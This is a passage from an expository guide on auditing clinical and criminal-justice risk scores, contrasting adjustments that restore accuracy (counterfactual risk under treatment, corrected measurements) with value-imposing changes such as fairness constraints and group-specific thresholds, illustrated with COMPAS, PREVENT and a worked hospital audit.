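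Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson (2023), in *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models*, give the general version. Write *Y*⁰ for the outcome a person would have without treatment. The target is the average of *Y*⁰ among people with the same calculator inputs, *X*\*:

E[*Y*⁰ | *X*\*] = E[ *I*(*A* = 0) × *Y* / P(*A* = 0 | *X*) | *X*\* ]

Here *Y* is the recorded outcome and *A* is 1 for treated people and 0 for untreated ones. *I*(*A* = 0) is 1 for an untreated person and 0 for anyone else. *X* contains everything needed to account for who got treated, such as family history. The developer needs *X* to calculate the weights, but the finished calculator can take only *X*\* as input.

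The formula gives the right answer under three assumptions:

- **Consistency:** an untreated person's recorded outcome is the one they would have under the "no treatment" in question.
- **Exchangeability:** among people with the same *X*, those who got treatment would have done as well without it as those who didn't get it.
- **Positivity:** every kind of person had some chance of going untreated.

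Positivity would fail if doctors had treated everyone with a family history. If nobody had recorded family history, exchangeability would fail, the weighted estimate would return to 9.6%, and the data would not reveal the mistake.

Boyer and colleagues applied the method to 4,149 people in a US heart study, where a model that ignored statins generally underestimated people's risk without the drugs. They also ran a simulation in which they knew the true answers. The weighted model predicted outcomes without treatment more accurately, with a mean squared error of 1.0 against 3.6 for the model that ignored treatment. But an auditor who relied on recorded outcomes would have rejected the weighted model, because its error on those was 5.5 and the other model's was 2.9.

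The same issue affects PREVENT, the calculator in the 2026 US cholesterol guideline. Lee, Onwuzurike and colleagues (2025), in *PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure*, studied 193,885 Californians over ten years, 49% of whom filled at least one statin prescription. Among those whose risk PREVENT put between 7.5% and 10%, 8.1% had a heart attack, a stroke or a fatal coronary event, close to the average prediction of 8.6%. But the figure was 13.5% among those who never took statins and 6.1% among those who did. Lee and colleagues warn that relying on PREVENT alone could leave people undertreated.

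PREVENT probably does understate the risk without statins, because its estimates match a population where half the people took an effective drug. But the comparison likely exaggerates the problem. Someone who had a heart attack in the second year, before starting statins, counted as never treated, while everyone in the statin group had stayed well long enough to get a prescription. Lee and colleagues also acknowledge that patients who start statins differ from those who don't. Treatment also varied a lot within the statin group, where only 11% had the drug for more than 80% of the follow-up.

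Raising PREVENT's estimates by the right amount would restore accuracy if the target is risk without statins, but reduce it if the target is risk under ordinary care. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) distinguishes a third target, the risk if the doctor does nothing, which may mean continuing a drug the patient already takes.

### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, apply this kind of reasoning to attributes such as race and sex. They call a prediction counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group:

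P(*Ŷ*_{*A*←*a*} = *y* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*) = P(*Ŷ*_{*A*←*a*′} = *y* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*)

*Ŷ* is the prediction, *A* is now the person's actual group, and *X* is everything else on record about them. The subscript *A*←*a*′ means the analyst sets the group to *a*′ in a causal model. To do this, the analyst infers the person's unobserved background from their record, changes the group, and recalculates everything the group affects. The simplest way to meet the condition is to predict only from things that group membership doesn't affect.

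In one example from "Counterfactual Fairness", removing the influence of race makes predictions more accurate. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else, so an insurer that charges more for red cars overcharges them. If the relationships are linear, adding race to the model fixes this by separating the group's taste in cars from aggression. Race doesn't affect accidents in this example, so removing its influence only corrects a distortion.

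Their main example is different because they believe race and sex affect the outcome itself, which is the first-year grades of 21,790 American law students. One of their fair models used an inferred quantity called "knowledge" and had a typical error of 0.929. The other used the parts of students' earlier marks that race and sex did not explain, and its error was 0.918. The error was 0.873 for a model with all the variables and 0.894 for one without race and sex.

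Kusner and colleagues accept this loss and openly change the target. They argue that if group membership affects the outcome, decisions should rest on the closest quantity that membership doesn't affect. The new target depends heavily on the causal model, which assumes that knowledge has the same distribution in every group. They concede that counterfactual assumptions are generally impossible to falsify, even with experiments on every variable.

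Selection adds another difficulty. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (2022) argues that models with independent background factors often can't give the right counterfactuals. The law school data, for example, cover only admitted students. Even if knowledge and race were unrelated among school leavers, admissions decisions could have made the two related among those students.

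*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) makes a more basic criticism, citing Rosenblatt and Witter, who showed that a counterfactually fair algorithm also satisfies demographic parity, and that any algorithm satisfying demographic parity can be modified to be counterfactually fair. So using the causal model may just result in equal rates for every group. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replies that the causal version also affects who gets chosen. Under demographic parity, a university could admit only the women who had faced the fewest barriers. Counterfactual fairness corrects for each applicant's barriers, but only "within the assumed causal graph".

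### Choosing the paths and measuring them

Few people would want to remove every influence of group membership. In *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, Nabi and Shpitser (2017) imagine a construction agency where gender could affect hiring directly, through the applicant's number of children, or through a strength test. They would block the first two paths and keep the third. An accounting firm could not justify using the same test, because its work doesn't require physical strength.

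Their method measures the effect along each path. The direct effect of gender on hiring is

direct effect = E[*Y*(1, *M*(0))] − E[*Y*(0, *M*(0))]

where 1 stands for men, 0 for women and *M* for the mediators, such as strength. *Y*(1, *M*(0)) is the hiring decision if the employer treated the applicant as a man but her strength and other job-related traits stayed the same. Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, add indirect effects, which run through mediators, and spurious effects, which come from background factors that are associated with group membership but not caused by it.

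The size of each effect is a factual matter, although the data may not be enough to determine it. Deciding which effects are unfair is the normative step. Nabi and Shpitser call this a "domain specific issue", and *Learning Optimal Fair Policies* (2018) says it generally needs input from policymakers, lawyers, bioethicists or the public. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) describes it as a choice for institutions. A related idea in US employment law, business necessity, can let employers use traits associated with a protected group if the job requires them. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2023) treats equal average predictions and equally informative predictions as two ends of a range. A rule's position in that range depends on how many causal paths business necessity excuses.

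Nabi and Shpitser tried their method on data from Broward County, assuming for illustration that race may fairly affect predictions through prior convictions. They estimated that the direct effect of race multiplied the odds of recorded reoffending by 1.3. Forcing this effect close to 1 lowered accuracy from 67.8% to 66.4%, while deleting race from the model lowered it to 64.0%.

Theory predicts some loss of measured accuracy. *Mind the Gap* (Plecko and Bareinboim, 2024) proves that, if there are no hidden confounders, the best possible score reproduces the group differences in the outcome along every causal path. Blocking a path that contributes to these differences therefore moves predictions away from the recorded outcome. In the simple linear example in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, removing a direct effect of size α narrows the gap between groups by α and adds α²/2 to the mean squared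 error, so removing an effect twice as large adds four times as much error. As with reweighing, these losses are real only if the recorded outcomes are accurate.

### Adding 5 points or 15

Suppose an employer tests applicants' skill at a job. Group A averages 70 and group B averages 55. Confusing wording makes the test understate the skill of everyone in B by 5 points, so B's real average is 60. The remaining 10 points are a real difference in skill, caused by worse schools. The two paths from group to score are

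group → confusing wording → score

group → schooling → skill → score

Consider an applicant from B who scores 55.

| Adjustment | Result | Target | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55 | None of those below | None |
| Add 5 | 60 | Her present skill | Supervised samples of the work, or a reworded test |
| Add 15 | 70 | Her skill if B had gone to schools as good as A's | A causal estimate, perhaps from lotteries for school places |

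Both adjustments can be accurate about their own targets, but only adding 5 points predicts how well she would do the job today, which makes it an accuracy-restoring correction. Adding 15 changes the target, and an employer might choose it because it thinks applicants shouldn't be disadvantaged by their schools' failings. The resulting score of 70 is 10 points too high as a forecast of how she would do now. If the employer presents the 70 as her present skill, the extra 10 points are a value-imposing adjustment.

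The larger adjustment is also ambiguous, because "equal schooling" could mean giving B the schools that A had or giving both groups schools of average quality. If the effect of schooling is proportional, average schools would put both groups at 65, raising B by 10 points and lowering A by 5. Like a race-based oximeter offset, adding 15 points could be right for the group on average but wrong for individual members. The dispute over how much of the lung-function gap comes from harmful exposures has the same structure.

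An employer that trains its recruits might instead want to predict something like their skill after a six-month course. If the course makes up for half of the lost schooling, the right forecast is 65. The employer can check this forecast by running the course and testing the recruits at the end.

### Is it meaningful to change someone's race?

Counterfactual fairness depends on what would happen if a person's race were different. Issa Kohler-Hausmann, Lily Hu and others object that this question has no clear meaning. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) explains why. Causal models assume modularity, which means that one can change a variable and trace the effects of that change alone. If race is socially constructed, it consists partly of facts such as a person's name and education. If Jamal, a Black job applicant, were white but kept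 his name and his degree from Howard University, a historically Black institution, the name and degree would also mean something different to an employer. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) adds that anyone who imagines a change of race must first specify what race is.

Defenders point to experiments such as one in which researchers randomly put Black- or white-sounding names on CVs. The CVs with white-sounding names got 50% more calls from employers. Some writers therefore replace race with something easier to change, such as an employer's perception of race, a signal of race or one of its components. Kusner and colleagues treat a change of race as shorthand for many specific changes, each of which may be possible alone even if nobody could make them all together.

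Mossé and colleagues think the narrower substitutes don't answer the objection. They keep race as a cause but treat it as a higher-level description of other facts, much as "red" covers crimson and scarlet. Changing someone's race in the model means changing some of those facts. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) avoids modularity by using "backtracking" counterfactuals, which keep the causal laws fixed and describe how the background would have differed if the person's race had been different.

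These replies make the question answerable, but the answer depends on which facts the analyst changes, and Mossé and colleagues accept that this choice involves a normative judgment. The objection doesn't affect estimates of risk without statins, because doctors can withhold a statin without changing anything else. It also has little force against either adjustment to the skill test, since both refer to changes in wording or schooling. "What would she score if we reworded the questions?" is clearer than "What would she score if she belonged to group A?", and an auditor can ask developers to rephrase their counterfactuals like the first question.

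### What to ask the developer for

An auditor should ask for a reason for every arrow in a causal diagram and for every arrow left out, because a missing arrow assumes an effect of zero. Two analyses of COMPAS scores show how much this matters. Nabi and Shpitser's diagram allowed a direct effect of race, and they estimated that it doubled the odds in their approximation of the score. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) used a diagram with no causal path from race to the score, which assumed that the direct and indirect effects were zero. It attributed a difference of 23 to 27 percentage points in the chance of a high score entirely to spurious paths.

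Developers can repeat the analysis with several plausible diagrams, as *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms* (2026) does with heart failure data. They shouldn't delete an arrow merely because it prevents them from estimating an effect, a practice Nabi and Shpitser call "redefining success". It is better to measure the missing variable or report a range.

**Sensitivity to unmeasured causes.** One common measure is the E-value, which shows how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to explain away a result. For a risk ratio *R* above 1, it is

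E = *R* + √(*R* × (*R* − 1))

For a ratio below 1, the analyst uses 1/*R* instead. *Cardiovascular outcomes and safety associated with statin therapy for primary prevention* reports that older people with diabetes who started statins had about 0.86 times the rate of cardiovascular disease of those who didn't. The E-value is therefore 1.6, so to account for the whole difference, a hidden factor would need an association ratio of at least 1.6 with statin use and at least 1.6 with disease.

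A weaker factor could still change the size of an adjustment. If family poverty caused 4 of the 10 points that the employer attributes to schools, the adjustment for equal schooling should be 11 points, not 15. The auditor should therefore ask for both an E-value and the range of adjustments that plausible hidden causes would produce.

**Each blocked path should have a written reason.** The reason should state why the influence is unfair for this particular use, who decided that, and how much the change reduces accuracy against the recorded outcome. If the developer says the path reflects an error in the records, the reason should cite evidence of the error. The paths left open need reasons too. An example in *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) permits the use of one background factor but treats another as discriminatory. A single figure for all spurious effects would therefore not show whether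 the model had followed that rule.

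## Thresholds and error-rate rules: keeping the estimate apart from the decision

Blocking a causal path changes the prediction. A hospital that wants to treat one group more generously can often leave the prediction unchanged and instead change the level of risk at which it acts for that group. Critics can then check the prediction against outcomes and argue separately about whether the group should be treated more generously.

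### How costs set a threshold

Suppose a treatment prevents heart attacks but has side effects. Call the harm of treating someone who would have stayed well *u*, and the harm of failing to treat someone who goes on to have a heart attack *m*. For a person with risk *p*, treatment has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *u*, and no treatment has an expected cost of *p* × *m*. Treatment is the better choice when *p* is above

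threshold = *u* / (*u* + *m*)

If a missed heart attack is four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, the threshold is 1/5, or 20%. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%. A person with a 15% risk gets treated at the 10% threshold but not at the 20% threshold, and the risk is 15% either way. Choosing the ratio is a value judgment, as it is with missed cases of low oxygen.

People disagree widely about such ratios. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites estimates that failing to flag a future reoffender is from 2.6 to more than 15 times as bad as flagging someone who would not reoffend. Ratios of 2.6 and 15 imply thresholds of about 28% and 6%.

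### Can scientists report only the probability?

Philosophers argued about separating estimates from decisions long before risk calculators existed. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) pointed out that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. We would want better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Philosophers now call the chance of such a mistake "inductive risk".

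Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists don't need to accept hypotheses at all. Suppose tests make it probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. That probability might be high enough to justify vaccinating pet monkeys but not children. Since no single verdict of safe or unsafe would serve both the vet and the doctor, the scientist can report the probability and let each of them weigh the consequences of a mistake.

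Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that reporting a probability means accepting a hypothesis about what the probability is, which again requires judging whether the evidence is good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept that hypothesis either, but he considered this one of the strongest objections to his view.

In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas (2000) argues that values enter before scientists have any probability to report. Her main example is a 1978 study in which Dow Chemical toxicologists gave rats the industrial pollutant dioxin for two years. Pathologists examined the same slides of the female rats' livers in 1978, 1980 and 1990, and counted a different number of tumours each time. In 1990 seven experts settled their disagreements by majority vote.

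Counting every borderline slide as cancer makes dioxin look more dangerous and may lead to needless regulation, while counting none of them may leave the public exposed. Douglas finds the same problem in choosing a significance level and a model for low doses. With only 50 rats at each dose, the study could not have detected a one-point rise in the cancer rate, so a dose that looked safe may have had an effect too small to see.

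Values have a direct role when they are themselves reasons for a choice. She rejects this role in reading data, so scientists may not see whatever suits them. In their indirect role, values help decide which errors to risk when the evidence is uncertain.

Douglas is right that a predicted risk can contain value judgments. A model trained on the more cautious reading of the slides would predict more cancer, and a user who saw only the prediction could not undo that choice. But the pathologists could report the borderline slides separately, and the modeller could calculate the risk under each reading. This would not remove every judgment, and Hicks, Magnus and Wright argue in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values* (2019) that no formal method can resolve all the trade-offs in scientific inquiry. Still, a risk with a stated range leaves much more of the decision to the user than a label of "safe"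 does.

### Where a preference for equality belongs

Jeffrey's advice has a modern counterpart in economics. Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, imagine a planner who must choose people for a limited number of jobs, loans or places on a programme. The planner wants good outcomes but gives those in a disadvantaged group extra weight. The best rule is to select a person when

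weight of the person's group × predicted outcome > cut-off

Suppose the weight is 1.25 for the disadvantaged group and 1 for everyone else. If a lender requires everyone else to have an 80% chance of repaying, the threshold for the disadvantaged group is 80% / 1.25 = 64%. The weights affect only the thresholds, so the planner still wants the most accurate predictions, using every informative variable, including group membership. Rambachan and colleagues call this "equity irrelevance".

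The result holds even if the recorded outcomes are biased. An employer might have only performance reviews from managers who underrate women. With enough data, the planner can predict the reviews as accurately as possible, convert those predictions into predictions of real productivity, and then set the thresholds. An auditor can inspect each step separately. The reviews would be useless only if the planner believed they carried no information about productivity.

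The argument depends on several assumptions:

- Everyone agrees on the outcome that matters. In the care-management case, they might not have agreed whether it was cost or illness.
- The planner controls both the prediction and the decision.
- The planner may use group membership in both. The 1991 ban rules this out for US employment tests.
- The planner has beliefs about how the recorded outcome relates to the true one. The training data can't supply these.

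When private firms make the decisions and some may want to discriminate, Rambachan and colleagues recommend that regulators require full disclosure of the data, training procedure and decision rule, but let firms use any variable that predicts the outcome. In their model this policy eliminates discrimination, though the model assumes that people with the same recorded characteristics have the same average outcome in every group.

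### COMPAS and the incompatibility results

The best-known dispute about error rates concerns two correct findings about COMPAS, the criminal risk score used in Broward County. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high risk. Northpointe, which developed the score, replied that people rated high risk reoffended at about the same rate whatever their race.

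Chouldechova explains how this can happen, using records of 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants. She shows that four quantities are always related:

false alarm rate = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *v*) / *v*] × (1 − miss rate)

Here *p* is the group's base rate of reoffending and *v* is the share of people rated high risk who reoffend. The false alarm rate is the share of non-reoffenders rated high risk, and the miss rate is the share of reoffenders rated low risk. For white defendants, *p* was 39%, *v* was 59.1% and the miss rate was 48%, which gives

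(0.39 / 0.61) × (0.409 / 0.591) × 0.52 = 23%

The base rate for Black defendants was 51%. If *v* and the miss rate were the same as for white defendants, their false alarm rate would have to be 37%. Lowering it to 23% without changing *v* would mean missing about 68% of the Black defendants who reoffend. A tool can therefore equalise *v* or both error rates, but not all three. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) describes two exceptions, when the groups have equal base rates and when the tool never raises a false alarm.

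These differences matter when a high rating brings a harsher penalty. If judges added a year to the sentence of everyone rated high risk, and the false alarm rates were 37% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants, then among defendants who would not reoffend, Black defendants would serve an average of 1.7 months more than white defendants.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for the scores themselves, before anyone applies a threshold. They ask for three things: calibration in each group, the same average score for people who have the event in both groups, and the same average score for people who don't. Call these two averages *x* and *y*. Calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate, so

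*p* = *p* × *x* + (1 − *p*) × *y*, which means *y* / (1 − *x*) = *p* / (1 − *p*)

The left side of the second equation is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be equal too. The only exception is perfect prediction, where *x* is 1, *y* is 0 and the division is undefined. Nearly meeting all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction.

Neither result forces a developer to distort the risk estimates to equalise errors in the decisions. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, cite work by Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar that gives the conditions under which calibrated scores can support decisions with equal error rates. "High risk" then no longer means the same thing in each group. Chouldechova thinks this may be the best option in some cases, and notes that using different cut-offs for each group can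 achieve it.

### Equal detection in a worked example

Suppose a hospital has accurate, calibrated risks for two groups and treats anyone whose risk is 20% or more.

| Group | People | Risk | Expected events | Treated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 10% | 40 | No |
| A | 200 | 30% | 60 | Yes |
| B | 400 | 10% | 40 | No |
| B | 100 | 40% | 40 | Yes |

The rule catches 60 of A's 100 events (60%) and 40 of B's 80 (50%). The risk estimates for B aren't too low, and the hospital applies the same threshold to everyone. The detection rates differ because a larger share of B's events occur among people at low risk. Similar base rates (here 16.7% and 16%) therefore don't guarantee equal detection at a shared threshold.

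The hospital could respond in several ways.

| Rule | Events caught in A and B | Change in events caught | Change in unnecessary treatments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat at 20% or more | 60% and 50% | – | – |
| Also treat 80 people in B at 10% | 60% and 60% | +8 | +72 |
| Stop treating about 33 people in A at 30% | 50% and 50% | −10 | −23 |
| Treat everyone at 10% or more | 100% and 100% | +80 | +720 |

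Treating 80 more people in B equalises detection, but 400 people in A with the same risk go untreated. It also raises B's false alarm rate from 14% to 31%, above A's 28%. The hospital originally judged one missed event to be as bad as four unnecessary treatments. By that standard, the change does more harm than good, because it causes nine unnecessary treatments for each extra event it catches.

The hospital might defend the change, perhaps because B has received worse care in the past and its missed events should count for more. But the hospital should then treat all 400 of B's lower-risk people if a missed event in B were more than nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, and none of them if it were less than nine times as bad. The number 80 comes from the goal of equal detection, so the change is a value-imposing adjustment to the decision, and the risk estimates remain as accurate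 as before.

### Equalising error rates after training

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) gives a general method for such changes. It takes a finished score and uses past outcomes to choose new decision rules for each group, which is called post-processing. One threshold per group is usually enough to equalise only the detection rate. Equalising the false alarm rate as well, a condition called "equalised odds", may require some random decisions. The hospital then picks two thresholds for a group, treats everyone above the higher one and nobody below the lower one, and decides at random for patients in between.

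Such a lottery can equalise averages and still treat similar people very differently. In the worked example, each of B's 400 lower-risk people might get a one-in-five chance of treatment. *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) objects that random rules make people's chances jump suddenly between one score and the next, and that members of one group may be unable to get the odds offered to another.

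Equalised odds also limits every group to the performance possible for the group with the least accurate predictions. Hardt and colleagues consider this an advantage because it gives the decision-maker a reason to collect better data on that group. Until the data improve, though, people in the other groups get less accurate decisions than they could have.

Hardt and colleagues also prove that the best decision rule satisfying such a constraint can always be built from the best unadjusted risk estimate and group membership. A developer who wants equal error rates therefore does not need to alter a good estimate.

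Some methods alter it anyway. Eberhard, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models*, train an ordinary model and then a second one that adds an amount *g* to each prediction. The second model learns from the first model's predictions and a fairness penalty, without using the true outcomes. The adjustment changes the mean squared error by

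average of *g*² + 2 × average of [(prediction − outcome) × *g*]

If the adjustments are unrelated to the original errors, the second term is zero and the error rises by the average of *g*². The adjustment isn't fitted to outcomes, so it improves accuracy only if it happens to offset existing errors. A company may find the method convenient because it doesn't have to retrain its model, but the adjusted number is no longer simply an estimate of risk.

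Calibrating a score and equalising its error rates are different tasks. In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) compared two fixes in 48 tests on synthetic patient records. Setting a separate threshold for each group narrowed the gap in error rates between groups in every test. Recalibrating each group's predicted risks gave better probabilities but narrowed the gap in only 19 tests.

### When biased labels make it a repair

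The conclusion from the worked example would change if the records were wrong. Suppose doctors recorded only 40% of the events among B's 400 lower-risk people. The model, trained on those records, predicts a 10% risk for them when the true risk is 25%. The original rule then catches only 40 of B's 140 true events, or 29%.

Treating 80 more people in B would now bring decisions closer to what the hospital intended and raise true detection to 43%. This is only a partial repair, because the figure of 80 still comes from the gap in the records. If the hospital corrected the risk to 25% and kept the 20% threshold, it would treat all 400. If doctors had instead missed events among A's lower-risk people, shifting treatment towards B would not fix the real error. The same caution applies to COMPAS, because its error rates are based on arrests and exclude undetected reoffending.

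An auditor can't tell what caused a gap from error rates alone. Hardt and colleagues show this with two imaginary lenders. The first lender's best score uses race, or a stand-in such as the language an applicant speaks at home. The second lender's best score uses only income. Income predicts repayment the same way for everyone, but it differs between groups. With suitable numbers, the scores, groups and repayments follow the same pattern for both lenders. Any test that uses only those three will give both lenders the same result, even though many people would call only the first discriminatory. The auditor also has to find out what the inputs mean and how the outcomes were recorded.

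### Can the adjustment be rewritten as a threshold?

When a developer has changed the scores, an auditor should ask whether a different threshold or cost would produce the same decisions from the original estimates. To check, the auditor finds the original risk *t* at which each group's decision now changes, then converts it into a cost ratio:

harm of a missed event / harm of an unnecessary treatment = (1 − *t*) / *t*

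Suppose a developer adds 5 percentage points to the predicted risk of everyone in B and keeps the treatment threshold at 20%. The hospital would treat the same people if it left the risks alone and used a threshold of 15% for B. These thresholds imply that a missed event is 5.7 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment in B and 4 times as bad in A. If the hospital changes the threshold instead of the risks, it can tell a patient in B with a 12% risk that it is 12%, not 17%. The estimate also remains useful to people with other decisions to make, like Jeffrey's vet, and the hospital can see that it has to defend weighing missed events more heavily in B than in A.

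Sometimes the original estimate is wrong, as when an oximeter reads too high. The developer should then correct the estimate before applying the threshold, rather than rewrite the adjustment.

Other adjustments can't be fully rewritten as thresholds or costs. Retraining a model under a fairness constraint, or deleting a variable, can change how people rank within a group, and no single threshold for the group will reproduce that. If the aim was to equalise error rates, Hardt and colleagues' proof implies that a rule based on the best estimate would have done at least as well. A lottery among people with the same risk can't be rewritten as a cost either, unless treatment and no treatment are exactly equally good for them.

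A decision may also have no threshold to move. Chouldechova considers a policy in which sentences rise steadily with the score. A court could be more lenient under that policy by changing how steeply sentences rise, without changing the scores. If the value judgment is in the labels, as with the borderline slides, changing the threshold won't reveal it, so the developer has to relabel the cases and recalculate the risks.

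The estimate is also harder to keep apart from the decision when people respond to the decision. Penn and Patty model people whose choice to comply with a rule depends partly on how an algorithm will classify them and on the consequences. If a tax office in this position changes its threshold or its fines, it changes how many people comply, so its old risk estimates may no longer be right. In the model, an institution can equalise error rates and then set different penalties for two groups so that they comply at the same rate. Equal base rates remove the conflict that Chouldechova described, but two people with the same classification may now face different fines. When people respond in this way, a risk estimate is accurate only for a specified policy, and an auditor should ask for new estimates and outcome data whenever the threshold or the penalty changes.

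## Carrying out the audit and reaching a verdict

Developers often change a score's inputs, label and threshold in one release and report only the combined result. Suppose a hospital scores patients with lung disease on their risk of serious illness over the next year, and gives everyone at 20% or above a place in a home nursing programme. The first version selected 84% of the patients in group A who later became seriously ill, but only 40% of those in group B. The hospital then announces a "more accurate" version that selects 75% of such patients in each group.

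The new version corrects patients' oximeter readings for measured skin tone, learns from records of illness instead of cost, and offers places in group B from a risk of 15%. An auditor can classify these changes in eight steps:

1. Record the stated target, population and use.
2. Separate the changes.
3. Find a reference measurement.
4. Compare the error before and after each change, on data that nobody used to build it.
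5. Ask whether the size of the change came from a measured error or from a desired gap.
6. Ask whether the developer would have made the change if it had moved results the other way.
7. Vary the value weights and see whether the estimates move.
8. Where no reference measurement exists, run a sensitivity analysis.

### Before looking at the results

In its funding application, written two years before the new version, the hospital says that the programme is for patients likely to become seriously ill within a year. This dated statement shows what the developers set out to predict, though not whether they chose well. Vague wording such as "patients who need support" would have made the first step easy to pass, because the hospital could have defended either cost or illness as the label.

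The choice of population can also make a developer look fairer than it is. *The Fragility of Fairness* gives the example of an employer with such a bad reputation that women know not to apply. Comparing its hires with its applicants could make the employer look fair.

Each of the three changes can be on or off, which gives eight possible versions of the score. The auditor should run all eight, because the effect of a change can depend on which others have been made. For example, correcting the oxygen readings reduces the error for group B by 2 percentage points if it is done first, but by 3 if it is done after the switch from predicting cost to predicting illness, because oxygen levels predict illness better than they predict cost. The auditor should report both figures, since neither alone is the true effect of the correction.

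A developer could hide one change inside another, for instance by adding five points to every score in group B and calling it part of the recalibration, so the auditor needs the code as well as the release notes. Some relevant changes may be outside the score. *The Fragility of Fairness* describes a bank that tests its loan approvals for fairness but sets interest rates with a separate system, even though those rates affect who can repay.

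As reference measurements, the auditor uses arterial blood tests for the oxygen readings and medical examinations for the predicted risks. The examinations cover 1,000 randomly chosen patients from each group, and the examiners don't know anyone's score. All the patients come from the year before the programme began, because nursing visits might prevent some of the illness that the score predicts.

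Agreement with a reference measurement means little if both share an error. A developer could exploit this by checking the oxygen correction against a second fingertip oximeter. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) notes that a company that publishes its own labelled data as proof of fairness can fool auditors through biased sampling, so the auditor should choose the test records.

### Comparing the versions

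The examinations found serious illness in 16% of group A and 20% of group B. The errors in the table are the average predicted risk minus these rates, in percentage points.

| Version | Error, A | Error, B | Ill patients selected, A | Ill patients selected, B | Verdict on the latest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +3 | −8 | 84% | 40% | – |
| Oxygen readings corrected | +3 | −6 | 84% | 45% | Restores accuracy |
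| Illness replaces cost as the label | 0 | 0 | 75% | 60% | Restores accuracy, given the stated target |
| Threshold for B lowered to 15% | 0 | 0 | 75% | 75% | Imposes a value on the decision |

With samples of this size, each error figure could be off by about 2.5 points. Blood tests from 400 new patients separately support the oxygen correction. The correction reduced the typical error of their readings (A_rms) from 3.4 points to 2.9 in group B and left it at 2.8 in group A.

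A comparison like this shows whether predictions moved closer to the examination results, but not why the developer made the change. It can also mislead if the developer tried twenty versions on the same patients and reported the best one. To prevent that, the auditor should choose which versions to compare and how to measure error before seeing any outcomes.

### Where the size of a change came from

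According to the hospital's working papers, the developers calculated the oxygen correction from blood tests on volunteers, and the new risks from examinations of earlier patients. Both changes were based on measured errors. The developers chose the threshold to get a desired result, trying 19%, then 18%, and then lower values until the score selected the same share of ill patients in both groups.

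This test reveals the aim of an adjustment, but the aim does not always show whether the result is accurate. A change made for the sake of equality can happen to be accurate, as reweighing is when the groups' true rates are equal. A developer might also choose the desired shift first and then look for a study that supports it. An auditor can check for this by asking whether the adjustment would change if the evidence did. If new blood tests halved the estimated oximeter error, a real correction would shrink accordingly.

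The sixth step is a reversal test. Suppose the blood tests had shown that oximeters read too low on dark skin, so that correcting them reduced the predicted risks in group B. The hospital would still have had to make the correction, because its plan, written before the tests, committed it to using the results whichever group they favoured. The diabetes correction described earlier would also pass the reversal test, since it made two groups with equal recorded rates unequal.

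A written commitment is easy to make, so past behaviour is better evidence. The auditor should look for errors that the developer knew about and left alone. Suppose four errors each lower the predicted risk in group B by one point and four others each raise it by one point, so they cancel out. A developer who fixes only the first four leaves group B's predicted risk four points too high, even though each fix is correct by itself. Failing the reversal test doesn't make a particular correction wrong, and a developer could pass the test by applying a bad correction consistently in both directions.

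The seventh step is to change the value weights and run the system again. If the hospital gave more weight to missed illness, its threshold would fall, but every patient's estimated risk would stay the same. In other systems, the estimates themselves would change. The final draft of the ISO/IEC technical specification *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024) lists a technique that trains a model both to reduce error and to bring groups' selection rates closer together. Giving more weight to the second aim changes people's predicted risks.

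A model can contain values even if its estimates don't change. The labels may contain a value judgment, as with the borderline liver slides, or the developer may have fixed the weight in the code, leaving nothing to vary. Estimates that do change haven't necessarily become worse, because a fairness constraint can sometimes recover the truth from faulty data.

The hospital's claim of greater accuracy is therefore true of two of the three changes. Those two corrections narrowed the gap between the groups in the share of ill patients selected from 44 points to 15, and the lower threshold removed the rest. One of the corrections also meant that some ill patients in group A were no longer selected, because the cost label had overstated that group's risk.

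Among the 1,000 patients examined in group B, the lower threshold adds 30 who became ill and 170 who did not. By using it, the hospital treats a missed illness as worse in group B than in group A, where 200 patients with the same 15% risk get nothing. The hospital may have good reasons for favouring group B, but accuracy can't be one of them, since the lower threshold did not improve it. If the funding application had promised to find the most expensive patients, the switch to illness would also need a different verdict, as a change of target.

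### When there is no reference measurement

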